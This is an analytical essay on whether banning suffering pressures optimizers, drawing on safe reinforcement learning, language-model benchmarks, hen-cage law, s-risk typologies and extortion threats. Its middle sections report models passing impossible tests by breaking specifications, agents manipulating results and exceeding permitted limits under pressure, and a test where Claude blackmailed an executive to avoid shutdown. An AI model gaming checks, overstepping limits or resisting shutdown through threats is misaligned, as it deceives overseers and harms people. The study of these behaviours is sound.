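Newer methods also focus on damping. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, when the agent's behaviour is held fixed, the exact solution to the ordinary formula jumps from a multiplier of zero if the cost is just under the limit to the highest permitted value if it is just over. Their smoother version met its average-cost budget in all six settings they tried. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports the same instability in a family of existing methods, and its own method met the set threshold in every task. It also finds that methods which confine an agent to an estimated safe region often leave both reward and cost low. Cautious enforcement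 can therefore keep an agent below a cap even when its reward favours using the remaining room.

A multiplier's value at a single moment is therefore a poor measure of pressure, and even its average deserves some caution. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there is little evidence on the automatic updates most researchers rely on.

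With a limit of zero, the equivalent of a total ban, the multiplier no longer tracks the shadow price. Average cost can't be negative, so under the update above *λ* never falls. Every accidental collision permanently raises it, whether or not the agent had anything to gain. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tightened the Safety Gym limit from 25 to 0, and the Lagrangian methods no longer reached a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training. A high multiplier under a total ban on suffering would likewise be weak evidence that the system had anything to gain by causing suffering.

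In a task without conflict and with a limit above zero, the update rule should bring the multiplier to zero as the agent learns, so that result isn't a finding about agents. Safety Gym doesn't supply a matching task without conflict, since nine of its environments contain no hazards and the other eighteen are meant to involve a trade-off. The satellite simulation by Massiani and colleagues is a better test because they changed the reward while keeping the same satellite and ban. The ban needed a penalty only when breaking it could increase the reward.

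### Language models and impossible tests

Researchers can't inspect a language model's objective because the model has no written formula that ranks outcomes, and nobody gives it rewards during these tests. Instead, they vary its instructions or surroundings, assuming that training has given it a strong tendency to finish what it starts. The word "reward" therefore has a looser meaning here than in the robot experiments.

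In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing collections and altered the automatic tests to conflict with the specifications. For example, a specification might imply that a function should return 2 for some input, while the altered test accepts only 3. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw. Any model that passes has broken the specification, so the pass rate on these tasks is the violation rate.

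GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection based on real software projects, when one expected value in the tests was wrong. When the tests also contradicted each other, it passed 54%, close to Claude Opus 4.1 (50%) and OpenAI's o3 (49%). On LiveCodeBench, a collection of short self-contained problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. The models had the same kind of incentive in both collections, so an incentive alone doesn't determine how often they break a rule. Part of the difference may come from the tools, since the researchers gave the models more of them for SWE-bench.

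On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions greatly reduced how often models broke the specification to pass. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked the models to pass all the tests. The next loosest dropped that request, but both models still broke the specification more than 85% of the time, so the request alone doesn't explain their behavior.

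In another experiment, the researchers let the models end a task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's violation rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The flag gave the models an acceptable way to finish without making the tests easier to pass honestly, much as a higher score for the harmless plan C would draw an optimizer away from plan B. However, the average violation rate rose from 33% to 38% when models could submit several attempts and see which tests had failed.

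The study has no condition that removes only the incentive. The unaltered tasks can't serve as one, because passing them doesn't show whether the model followed the specification. Hiding the tests brought successful violations close to zero, but it removed both the incentive and the opportunity.

### Performance targets against workplace rules

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests the conflict in simulated workplaces. Each of its 40 scenarios sets a performance target against ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that needs at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 people in the database qualify. Every scenario has one version in which the agent is told to achieve the result ("we must ensure") and another in which it is only told what depends on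 the result. A panel of four language models rated each run from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a median rating of 3 or more as an intentional violation.

| Model | Target as incentive | Target as demand | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
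| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

In scenarios that a model completed in both versions, the agents broke the rules in 34% of cases when the target was a demand and in 29% when it was an incentive. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and three models broke the rules more often under the incentive. Li and colleagues suggest that an explicit demand sometimes triggers a model's training to refuse, while a gentler incentive doesn't. Both versions contain a target, so the comparison is between a stronger push and a weaker one. Measuring how many of these violations the target caused would require a version without a target.

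Claude Opus 4.7 faced the same conflicts as the other models and had no violations in 80 runs, which qualifies the "when" half of the claim. Forty scenarios are too few to establish that it never fails, and the researchers put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 9% of scenarios. Still, a conflict between a target and a rule can clearly produce far fewer violations than usual. One explanation is that training has made the rule count for as much as the target. In that case the objective doesn't favour breaking the rule, even though the instructions seem to.

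Newer models do not reliably do better. The violation rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. It fell in five of the nine model families, but none of those drops was clearly larger than would be expected by chance.

In two scenarios with nearly the same data and tools, agents manipulated the results in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal paper, but in 4.5% when preparing an application to renew a research grant. Both scenarios involved a statistical threshold that the unmanipulated data might miss. The models seem to have weighted honesty differently in each setting, which would make it hard to predict the pressure on a rule from the target alone.

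Most of the violations weren't misunderstandings. When the researchers later showed the models their own runs to judge, seven of the eleven models with violations rated at least 82% of those runs as unethical.

### Turning up the pressure to finish

The newest of these studies comes closest to varying the pressure while holding the rule fixed. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organizations. In each, a user gives an agent a routine job and leaves. The agent can do most of the job, but finishing it requires something the user has no authority to permit, such as making a payment that still lacks a signature. The agent can either stop and report back or break the rule and finish.

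The researchers ran each task with and without what they call persistence. In the persistent version, they instructed the agent to keep going until the job was fully done, and if it stopped early, an automated message sent it back to work up to six times. They placed the rule either in an internal document or in the user's request. The violation rates below are averages over 12 open models.

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
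|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Persistence raised the rate of rule-breaking in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and the rise was statistically significant in 14 of them. The rate varied widely between models. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

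Persistence also made the runs longer, raising the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41. A longer run offers more chances to break a rule by mistake, which could account for some of the increase in violations. Several findings suggest that it isn't the main explanation. Lee and colleagues found that half of the added violations happened before any automated message arrived. When the automated message contained only its opening label, without the instruction to continue, the violation rate didn't differ significantly from the rate without persistence in 23 of the 24 combinations. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample that another model reviewed, 89% of agents had written the rule down before they broke it. They most often gave the user's goal as their reason.

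The instruction to finish increased violations of a rule that the agents had read, but moving the rule from a document to the user's request had a larger effect. Without the instruction to finish, Gemma 4 31B broke the rule in 66.0% of tasks when it was in a document and in 1.5% when the user stated it. The rule and the incentive were the same in both cases, so the model apparently treated the rule as more binding when it came from the user. For a ban on suffering, this suggests that the pressure on an agent to finish and the weight it gives the ban both matter, and that the weight can depend on something as superficial as where the ban appears.

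Even in the runs that produced the 32.2% figure, the agent had an incentive to break the rule, because it could not finish the job otherwise. The study includes tasks with no rule, but they serve to identify agents that are too cautious to do permitted work. It tested only open models in a single software framework. However, Lee and colleagues had in mind a real incident in which OpenAI agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up and increasingly exceeded their permitted limits on tasks they couldn't solve.

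### People who stop at a threshold

Human behaviour offers a cleaner measure, because economists can count how many people end up right beside a boundary. Suppose the tax rate jumps once income passes a certain level. People who would have earned far less have no reason to react. Some who would have earned slightly more will decide the extra income is no longer worth the effort and stop at the threshold. If enough do, the distribution of incomes spikes there, which economists call bunching.

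To estimate how many extra people have incomes near the threshold, economists sort incomes into narrow bins and count the people in each. They fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around the threshold, and use it to estimate how many people would have been in those bins without the jump in tax. The excess is the actual number minus this estimate. If the curve predicts 100 people in each bin near the threshold, and the bins around it together hold 81 more people than predicted, the excess mass is 0.81, or 81% of the number predicted for one bin.

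In *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) found such a spike among Danish wage earners at the threshold for the top tax bracket, where the share of each extra krone that a worker keeps falls by about 30%. They used tax records from 1994 to 2001 and bins 1,000 kroner wide. The spike moved when the government moved the threshold, so a preference for round numbers or some other feature of the wage distribution is unlikely to explain it.

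The spike is real but small. An excess of 0.81 bins implies that the typical worker at the margin gave up only about 800 kroner of income to stay under the threshold. The economists attribute much of this to friction, because most employees can't choose their exact hours or salary. The self-employed can adjust more easily, and their spike is far larger. A capable optimizer would presumably face less friction than either group, so it should stop much closer to a boundary that reduces its reward.

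The comparison is limited because people may cross a tax threshold if they pay the higher tax, whereas a ban is supposed to stop them. Bunching also comes from many people with different preferences, while an optimizer has one objective. But the tax studies include an estimate of where people would have been without the threshold, which the agent studies mostly lack.

### Conflict by design, and violations by accident

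The agent studies use tasks in which the rule and the goal conflict. Ray and colleagues wanted environments with a meaningful trade-off, Zhong and colleagues made honest success impossible, and Lee and colleagues made sure that obeying the rule always left the job unfinished. This is sensible if the aim is to find out how agents handle a conflict, but the violation rates don't measure how often rules and goals conflict in ordinary use. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading its rates as estimates of real incidents. This limitation matters because the main dispute about a ban on suffering is how often it would conflict with the goal.

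The "only when" half has much less support. Apart from the satellite simulation, the best argument for it is theoretical. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) considers a system that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scorer overrates every answer by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the system picks the same answer. An error matters only if it favours some behaviour over others. Likewise, a coverage gap doesn't matter if the plans in it score no better than the rest.

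Violations can occur without a conflict between the rule and the reward, even if pressure against the rule requires one. In the study by Li and colleagues, the panel rated runs from 0 to 2 if they were safe, self-corrected or merely negligent, so these didn't count as intentional violations. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate of intentional violations but the third-highest average rating, 1.68. Even if all 12 of its intentional violations had received a 5, its other 62 runs would have averaged about 1, which suggests a good deal of carelessness or late correction. GPT-5.5 had more intentional violations but an average rating of only 0.71.

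Training itself causes some accidents. According to Ray and colleagues, standard agents that learn from fresh experience have to keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. A robot that has just started training in Safety Gym will hit vases before it has learned where the reward is, and it would hit them even if they were nowhere near its goal.

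## Suffering as a means, as a by-product and as coincidence

How often a ban on suffering would conflict with an objective depends on what suffering contributes to high-scoring plans. Two questions help settle this for a given scenario. Would the score fall if the suffering vanished and nothing else changed? Would it fall if the process that causes the suffering stopped and the rest of the plan stayed the same?

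An electric fence keeps cattle in a field because the shock hurts. Cattle that felt nothing would walk through it, so their pain is a means to the farmer's goal. A dentist's drill also hurts, but a patient under anaesthetic gets the same filling, so the pain is a by-product of necessary drilling. When a driver runs over a hedgehog in the dark, neither the collision nor the animal's pain helps the driver get home, so the pain is coincidental.

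| Role of the suffering | Score falls without the suffering? | Score falls without the process? |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Yes | Usually |
| By-product | No | Yes |
| Coincidence | No | No |

The answers depend on what counts as the process. If it is the collision, the driver would lose nothing by avoiding it. If it is driving fast at night, the driver would get home later without it, and the hedgehog's pain is a by-product of speed. It seems best to pick the smallest part of the plan whose removal would have prevented the suffering. Sometimes several parts qualify, and removing each would sacrifice something different.

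### Tracing the path to the score

The two questions have a basis in work on causal models. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw an agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One point in the diagram is the agent's decision, another is its utility (its score), and the rest are features of the world. They then ask whether the agent has an instrumental control incentive on some feature *X*, that is, whether influencing *X* is a means to a better score.

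To define this, they imagine that the agent could choose its influence on *X* separately from its influence on everything else. Let *U* be the score under an optimal policy, and let *U*(*X*ᵈ) be the score if *X* took the value it would have had under decision *d*, while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent knows when it decides,

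expected *U*(*X*ᵈ) ≠ expected *U*.

This is close to asking what would happen to the score if only the suffering changed. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive can exist in a diagram exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the score.

For the electric fence, the causal chain runs from the decision to switch on the current, through the cattle's pain, to their staying in the field and then to the farmer's score. For the dentist, it runs from the decision through the drilling to the filling. Another arrow leads from the drilling to the pain and ends there, so the dentist has an incentive to control the drilling but not the pain. For the driver, one chain leads from the choice of route to getting home, and a separate one leads from the route through the collision to the hedgehog's pain. Neither the collision nor the pain affects the driver's score.

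The dentist's diagram shows why a system with no incentive to cause suffering may still cause a great deal of it. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition of an incentive. Even if every optimal policy changed *X* in the same way, there would be no incentive to change it if *X* had no effect on the score.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so the system has an incentive to make users more emotional. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions is then no longer a means of earning reward, but it may still be a side effect of the posts the system chooses. Similarly, if a designer removed every reward for causing suffering, a system might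 still cause it as a by-product of a useful process.

The diagrams leave out two things that matter for a ban. Everitt and colleagues point out that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. The arrows also don't show whether the agent wants more of *X* or less. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) raises a similar problem with an earlier definition of intention. That definition implies that a robot surgeon intends to influence whether the patient lives, but it can't identify which outcome the robot intends. If a hen lays fewer eggs because of her injuries, her pain may be on the path to the farmer's profit even though the farmer would gain by reducing it. Asking whether the score would *fall* without the suffering avoids this confusion.

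A penalty for suffering also makes suffering affect the score, so both questions have to be asked about the objective without the ban. In practice, the penalty depends on detected suffering, which the optimizer can reduce either by preventing suffering or by making it harder to detect. The penalty gives it an incentive to do either.

### Harm that serves a purpose

Moral philosophers have long made a similar distinction. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing it intentionally would be wrong. In the standard example, a terror bomber kills civilians to demoralize the enemy, while a strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory knowing that civilians nearby will die.

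*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) uses causal models to distinguish an action's intended effects from its by-products. Someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine becomes poorer, but that isn't why they do it. The paper proposes to find the intended effects of an action by controlling for some of its effects. For example, one could refund the coin and see whether the person still buys coffee, then disconnect the coffee supply and see whether they stop.

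The philosopher Warren Quinn revised the doctrine in 1989. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to serve the agent's purpose, and whether the harm comes from that involvement. His version deals with a well-known puzzle in which a terror bomber claims that he doesn't need the civilians to die, only to seem dead until the war ends. On Quinn's view this is no defence, because the bomber is still using the civilians.

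The two questions can have different answers. If the appearance of death would demoralize the enemy just as well, the actual deaths are a by-product. Farmed hens are a similar case. The farmer uses the hens for profit and the harm comes from that use, so under Quinn's distinction it belongs with the terror bombing. Yet a hen that laid as many eggs without pain would be worth at least as much to the farmer. Quinn wanted to know which harms are harder to justify, while pressure on a ban depends on whether a harmless version would score as well, which can be true even when an optimizer uses its victims in Quinn's sense.

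### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

S-risks are usually classified by the intentions of those who cause them. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) distinguishes three kinds. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way to reach some other goal causes suffering, while agential s-risks are deliberate. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as would be the case if wild animals suffered on a great many planets.

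Baumann describes his examples as informed guesses and thinks together they may account for only a small fraction of s-risks. The table sorts them by the role suffering plays.

| Example | Category in Baumann | Role of the suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Farming that produces cheap food | Incidental | By-product |
| Experiments on sentient beings | Incidental | By-product, or a means if the pain is what the experiment studies |
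| Violent games with sentient characters | Incidental | By-product, or a means if the audience wants real pain |
| Spreading wild animals to other planets | Incidental | By-product if the objective values wildlife, otherwise coincidence |
| Sadism, hatred and revenge | Agential | Means |
| Threats in an escalating war | Agential | Means |
| Wild animals that no agent has affected | Natural | None, since there is no plan to score |

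Most of the incidental examples are by-products, and a few could be means. An incidental s-risk can therefore put a lot of pressure on a ban. Baumann's definition allows for this, because it includes agents who would prefer an alternative without suffering "in theory" but won't give up what it would require. A ban would force them to give that up.

The word "incidental" describes an agent's attitude to a harm. A company may be indifferent to the suffering in its supply chain and still lobby hard against a rule that would end it.

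Natural suffering would create pressure against a ban only if the ban required an optimizer to prevent existing suffering as well as avoid creating more. Prevention would use up resources, so the optimizer's score would rise if the requirement were looser. A ban on only *creating* suffering wouldn't require the optimizer to do anything about wild animals it leaves alone.

Agents who value suffering for its own sake put the most obvious pressure on a ban. For a sadist, suffering is the goal rather than a means, but the test treats it like a means because the score falls if the suffering vanishes. Retribution can work the same way. A post on the economics website Econlib says that making extremely evil people suffer is "actually very good". An objective based on that view would reward suffering in people who met its standard of guilt, but would not reward painless punishment.

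A ban could still stop such an agent if the ban covered every mind that could suffer. If it covered only humans, a sadistic optimizer would have a strong reason to build minds that suffer but don't count as human. The only harmless way to satisfy the optimizer would be to deceive it with victims who merely act as if they are in pain, and that works only if its objective depends on what it believes.

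### Hens after the cage ban

Factory farming is a real case of suffering as a by-product, with a long record of bans and responses to them. (Baumann notes that it isn't an s-risk, because its scale is too small to meet the definition.) An egg producer that competes on price is roughly an optimizer whose objective is cheap eggs. Its profit wouldn't fall if its hens stopped feeling pain and laid as before, but its costs would rise if it had to stop keeping them in cages.

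The European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) banned barren battery cages from 1 January 2012. In their last years, these cages had to provide at least 550 square centimetres per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper. The directive allows "enriched" cages with at least 750 square centimetres per hen, a nest, perches, and litter for pecking and scratching. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* (2023) reports that producers moved to enriched cages, which are still too small for a hen to flap her wings. In the UK, according to the industry site Egg Info, producers installed "colony" cages that each hold 40 to 80 birds.

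The outcome resembles a nearest unblocked strategy. The law banned one type of cage, and many producers chose another that kept most of what made the old one profitable. They didn't find this option by searching for a loophole, since lawmakers wrote it into the directive. In 2025, 143 million hens, or 35.7% of the EU flock, were in enriched cages, according to the European Commission's *Market Situation for Eggs* (2026). The share was 62% in Poland and zero in Austria, so factors other than the EU-wide ban and the cost of cages must also influence what producers choose.

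The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, has estimated how much suffering the change prevented. Its researchers estimate the time an average hen spends in pain at four levels of intensity by multiplying the duration of pain from each harm by the share of hens affected. For example, if a fracture causes 10 hours of pain and 70% of hens have one, the average is 7 hours. "Disabling" pain, the second-worst level, rules out any enjoyment. *Welfare Footprint Project*, a summary of the work, reports that a hen in a cage-free aviary has 275 fewer hours of disabling pain than one in a conventional cage, and 2,313 fewer hours of pain at the next level down.

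According to Our World in Data, moving from a conventional cage to an enriched one also greatly reduces disabling pain, but it reduces milder kinds of pain much less. These figures are rough. For Rethink Priorities, three animal welfare scientists independently repeated four of the institute's estimates for farmed chickens. Their results overlapped fairly little, although the institute's figures tended to be conservative.

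Getting rid of cages would still leave a lot of pain. Commercial hens lay about 320 eggs over 70 to 80 weeks, compared with about 80 a year in 1900. Some of the calcium for the shells probably comes from the hens' bones, which then break easily. *Welfare assessment of laying hens in furnished cages and non-cage systems* cites a study in which 50 to 80% of hens in non-cage systems had old fractures. An earlier study found fractures in 25% of hens in such systems and 5% of hens in conventional cages. Newer research disputes whether cage-free hens are at greater risk, but caged and cage-free hens both belong to breeds that farmers selected for high output.

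Hens suffer partly because of the cage and partly because of the breed, so the smallest change that would prevent the suffering differs for each harm. A ban on cages doesn't limit breeding for more eggs, and the industry is aiming for 500 eggs per hen in about 100 weeks.

Prices give some idea of the pressure. In one week of 2026, cage eggs sold for €269 per 100 kilograms in the EU and barn eggs for €298, which is 11% more, or about 1.7 cents for a 60-gram egg. The cost of switching may be much lower. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked EU draft that would phase out the remaining cages and raise production costs by an estimated 0.3 cents per egg, a third of which would come from ending the killing of male chicks. That figure may be an average that includes farms with no cages to replace.

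Even a small difference can matter to a producer that has to compete. A Dutch farmer who keeps pigs without cages told The Brussels Times' *End of Cage Age* (2026) that farms like hers are "stuck" competing with cheaper products from caged animals. The directive also doesn't cover producers outside the EU. EU egg imports from Ukraine rose from 26,000 tonnes in 2022 to 121,000 in 2025, but the trade figures don't show whether cage rules contributed. Total egg imports still equal only about 3% of EU production.

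### When the harmless option is cheaper

If suffering is only a by-product, a better process could make it unnecessary. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) argues for optimism on this basis. People are "generally not evil, just lazy", so they cause suffering only where it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, and technology should move people towards them. For example, growing meat without animals would avoid hurting them, and robots with no conscious experience could harvest cocoa. Cars and trucks have already replaced most working horses and mules.

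West's best example is a ban on overworking delivery horses in a city where every company uses vans. Nobody needs to enforce the ban. A company would gain nothing if it were lifted, so its shadow price is zero.

The history of chickens is less encouraging, as West recounts. Farmers once had to let their birds outside some of the time to prevent vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins let farmers keep the birds indoors for life, and antibiotics let farmers pack them closely together. Both inventions made production more efficient and probably made the birds' lives worse. One commenter on West's post objects to the word "lazy" because it took work to rebuild the housing so that each chicken had less space, and thinks "greedy" is a better description.

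Efficiency also depends on what people want. A participant in the discussion of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* asks why anyone wastes energy on raising animals when people could eat the soybeans directly. The answer is that many people want meat. Another participant points out that what one person calls efficient, many others would call "weird" and therefore undesirable. If consumers insist on meat from an animal, cultured meat can't fully replace it at any price. Similarly, if an AI system's objective specified a process instead of its product, a more efficient way to make the product couldn't fully replace that process.

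Other commenters question the premise that efficient solutions rarely involve suffering. Someone who wanted a realistic role-playing game might find it easiest to simulate conscious characters. Suffering might also be useful for motivating, punishing or experimenting on digital minds. West accepts that his argument would be weaker if learning required suffering, though he would find that surprising. He doesn't claim to have refuted concerns about s-risks.

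The argument also relies on people being willing to make some effort to reduce suffering. An indifferent optimizer would make no such effort and would keep using a harmful process that was even slightly cheaper. A ban can make up for the missing preference. If cultured meat cost 2% more than farmed meat, an indifferent optimizer would choose farmed meat, but a penalty slightly larger than that difference would change its choice. Technology can therefore make a ban easier to keep long before the harmless option becomes the cheapest.

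### What the nearest allowed plan contains

Whether a ban prevents suffering or only changes its form depends on how many points the optimizer loses by making its plan harmless and how many it loses by getting around the ban. In the earlier example, the blocked plan A scores 14 points and plan B, which the ban misses, scores 13.5, so getting around the ban loses half a point. The score of C, the best harmless plan, depends on whether the suffering is a means, a by-product or a coincidence.

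Suppose first that the objective rewards suffering for its own sake, and that suffering supplies 10 of A's 14 points. If nothing else earns those points, C scores 4. The optimizer would choose even a very elaborate way around the ban that lost many points over C, so the nearest allowed plan will contain suffering if the ban has any usable gap. When suffering is only a tool, something else may do the same job. A farmer who replaces an electric fence with a wooden one loses only the difference in cost. If that difference lowers the score by 2 points, C scores 12 and B still wins, but with a cheaper fence C could win.

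When suffering is a by-product, the harmless plan, C, scores lower only because it has to separate the suffering from the useful process. If that lowers its score by 2 points, the optimizer again picks B, as many egg producers did when they moved to enriched cages. If a new method reduces the loss to 0.3 points, C scores 13.7 and wins. A would still have won without the ban, so here the ban prevents the suffering.

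The suffering of hens or other minds in B is not why the optimizer favours it. Among plans that carry out the useful process equally well, those with more suffering have no advantage. But the nearest allowed plan keeps the process, and it will also keep the suffering if both depend on the same feature, such as a modern hen's high output.

If the suffering is coincidental, removing it doesn't lower the score, and C scores 14. Getting around the ban would lose half a point, so the optimizer doesn't favor it. A harm that the ban doesn't cover may still survive by chance, but the search doesn't favor more of it.

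## Suffering used to coerce other agents

Suppose two AI systems want the same power station. One cares about suffering, perhaps because its designers gave it human values. The other cares only about the station, and threatens to create a million minds in agony unless the first system hands it over. Sotala and Gloor list such extortion among the ways a highly capable system might produce suffering on an astronomical scale. It is the clearest case of suffering as a means, because a threat to create minds that felt nothing would give the target no reason to yield.

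### What a threat is worth

A threat to create suffering minds works only if the target disvalues suffering, can meet the demand, and believes the threatener will follow through. The last condition is harder to meet. Once the target has refused, creating the minds uses up resources and gains nothing, so a threatener that decided afresh at that point would not do it. The threatener can avoid this problem by committing in advance, for instance by building a subagent that carries out the threat automatically and letting the target inspect it. Even then, the threat is worth making only if the target might yield.

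Let *G* be the threatener's gain if the target yields, *C* the cost of carrying out the threat if it doesn't, and *p* the chance that it yields. The threat is then worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose a threat to cause suffering has an even chance of success. The threatener gains 100 points if the target yields and loses 5 if it has to carry out the threat, so the threat is worth 50 − 2.5 = 47.5 points on average. Now suppose a ban on suffering rules this threat out. The threatener's best substitute involves no suffering and would lose it the same 5 points if carried out, but the target would yield only 30% of the time. The substitute is worth 30 − 3.5 = 26.5 points, so the ban lowers the threatener's expected score by 21 points. Without any substitute, the ban would lower it by the full 47.5.

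If the target never yields, the threat is worth −5, so the threatener does better to make no threat and score zero. In that case the ban doesn't lower its score. Between these cases, the threat breaks even when *p* = *C*/(*G* + *C*), which is 5/105 here, or about 4.8%. Threatening a target that yields one time in twenty is therefore still barely worthwhile.

The cost could be much lower than 5. A civilization might arrange matter to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's argument that even a weak preference for pleasure would lead civilizations to make more of the matter that produces pleasure. They reply that someone might make the matter that produces suffering to extort agents who want less suffering. If such efficiency cut the cost to 0.5, the threat would break even with about a 0.5% chance that the target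 yields.

If the target can't tell a bluff from real suffering, the bluff would work just as well. The ban would then hinder the threatener little, since the only extra work is making a convincing fake. Real suffering works better only against a target that can check whether the suffering is real.

### Threats that a ban would miss

A threatener under a ban would compare the remaining threats. The table extends the example with invented figures, on the assumption that a third party charges 10 points on top of the usual cost, but only if it has to carry out the threat.

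| Threat | Chance that the target yields | Value to the threatener | If the target refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering that the ban covers | 0.5 | 47.5, but blocked | – |
| Suffering in minds the ban doesn't recognize | 0.5 | 47.5 | The same amount of suffering |
| Suffering that a third party causes for a fee | 0.5 | 42.5 | The same amount of suffering |
| Destruction of other things the target values | 0.3 | 26.5 | A loss, but no suffering |

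A threatener's best substitute for banned suffering is the suffering of minds the ban doesn't cover, provided the target cares about them. For example, a ban might cover only humans and animals while the target also cares about software minds. The threatener would then lose nothing by switching to them, and the ban would protect nobody. If the target doesn't care about software minds, threatening them has no force.

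People have used third parties in a similar way. Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, cite the American practice of "extraordinary rendition", which took terrorist suspects to other countries for interrogation. They treat it as evidence that those who use torture face moral and legal consequences, and so have an incentive to find ways around them. A rule against creating suffering may not cover paying someone else to create it, and the victims would be no better off.

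An agent can make many kinds of threats that don't involve suffering, such as threatening to kill people painlessly, wreck a forest or publish a secret. A ban that pushes it towards one of these has done what its designers asked, even though painless killing is still harmful.

A rule that tolerates a small risk of suffering, as Bajgar and Horenovsky's does for violations of rights, would also permit threats of suffering that are almost certain to succeed. A threat with a 99.95% chance of success has only a one-in-two-thousand chance of ending in suffering, so it would pass a limit of one in a thousand. The more the target fears the suffering, the more likely it is to give in, and the more easily the threat passes. Designers could close this gap by forbidding threats of suffering no matter how likely the target is to give in.

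Language models have already made threats in experiments, though with a different kind of leverage. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude threatened to tell his wife and superiors. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a version of Anthropic's account as survey material. In that version, models from every major provider Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do harmful things, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when they faced obstacles to their goals. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, and knew of no cases outside experiments at the time.

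The executive would presumably have suffered if Claude had carried out its threat, but Claude was relying on his fear of exposure, and a ban aimed at severe suffering might well have allowed the threat. The experiments make it plausible that a system in a conflict will look for leverage. They don't test whether it would choose suffering over another kind of leverage, because the models couldn't create minds to hurt.

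### Why a threatener might not have to act

If the target yields, the threatener has what it wanted and no reason to lose 5 points by hurting anyone. Threats that are certain to work therefore cause no suffering, and neither do threats that are certain to fail, because a well-informed threatener doesn't make them. Any other threat it makes ends in suffering with probability 1 − *p*. This is half the time in the first example and about 95% of the time close to the break-even point, so threats that are only just worth making are the most dangerous.

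A target can try to push *p* below the break-even point by committing never to give in. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, calls this "threatener-hostile" because it makes threats less attractive. Threateners then have a reason to punish targets that make this commitment, to discourage others from doing the same, and they would direct the punishment at something the target really cares about. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks a strong commitment to refuse might still be valuable. In the example, though, the target would have to convince the threatener that it will refuse more than 95% of the time.

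### Torture and the promise to stop

Baliga and Ely give a more specific reason to doubt that inflicting suffering is worthwhile for the one who inflicts it. They model an interrogator who wants information from a suspect but doesn't know whether he has any. In each round, the interrogator demands information that can be checked, such as the location of a bomb, and the suspect either reveals it or suffers. Torture also has drawbacks for the interrogator, because it is abhorrent, may be illegal, and takes up staff who could be questioning someone else.

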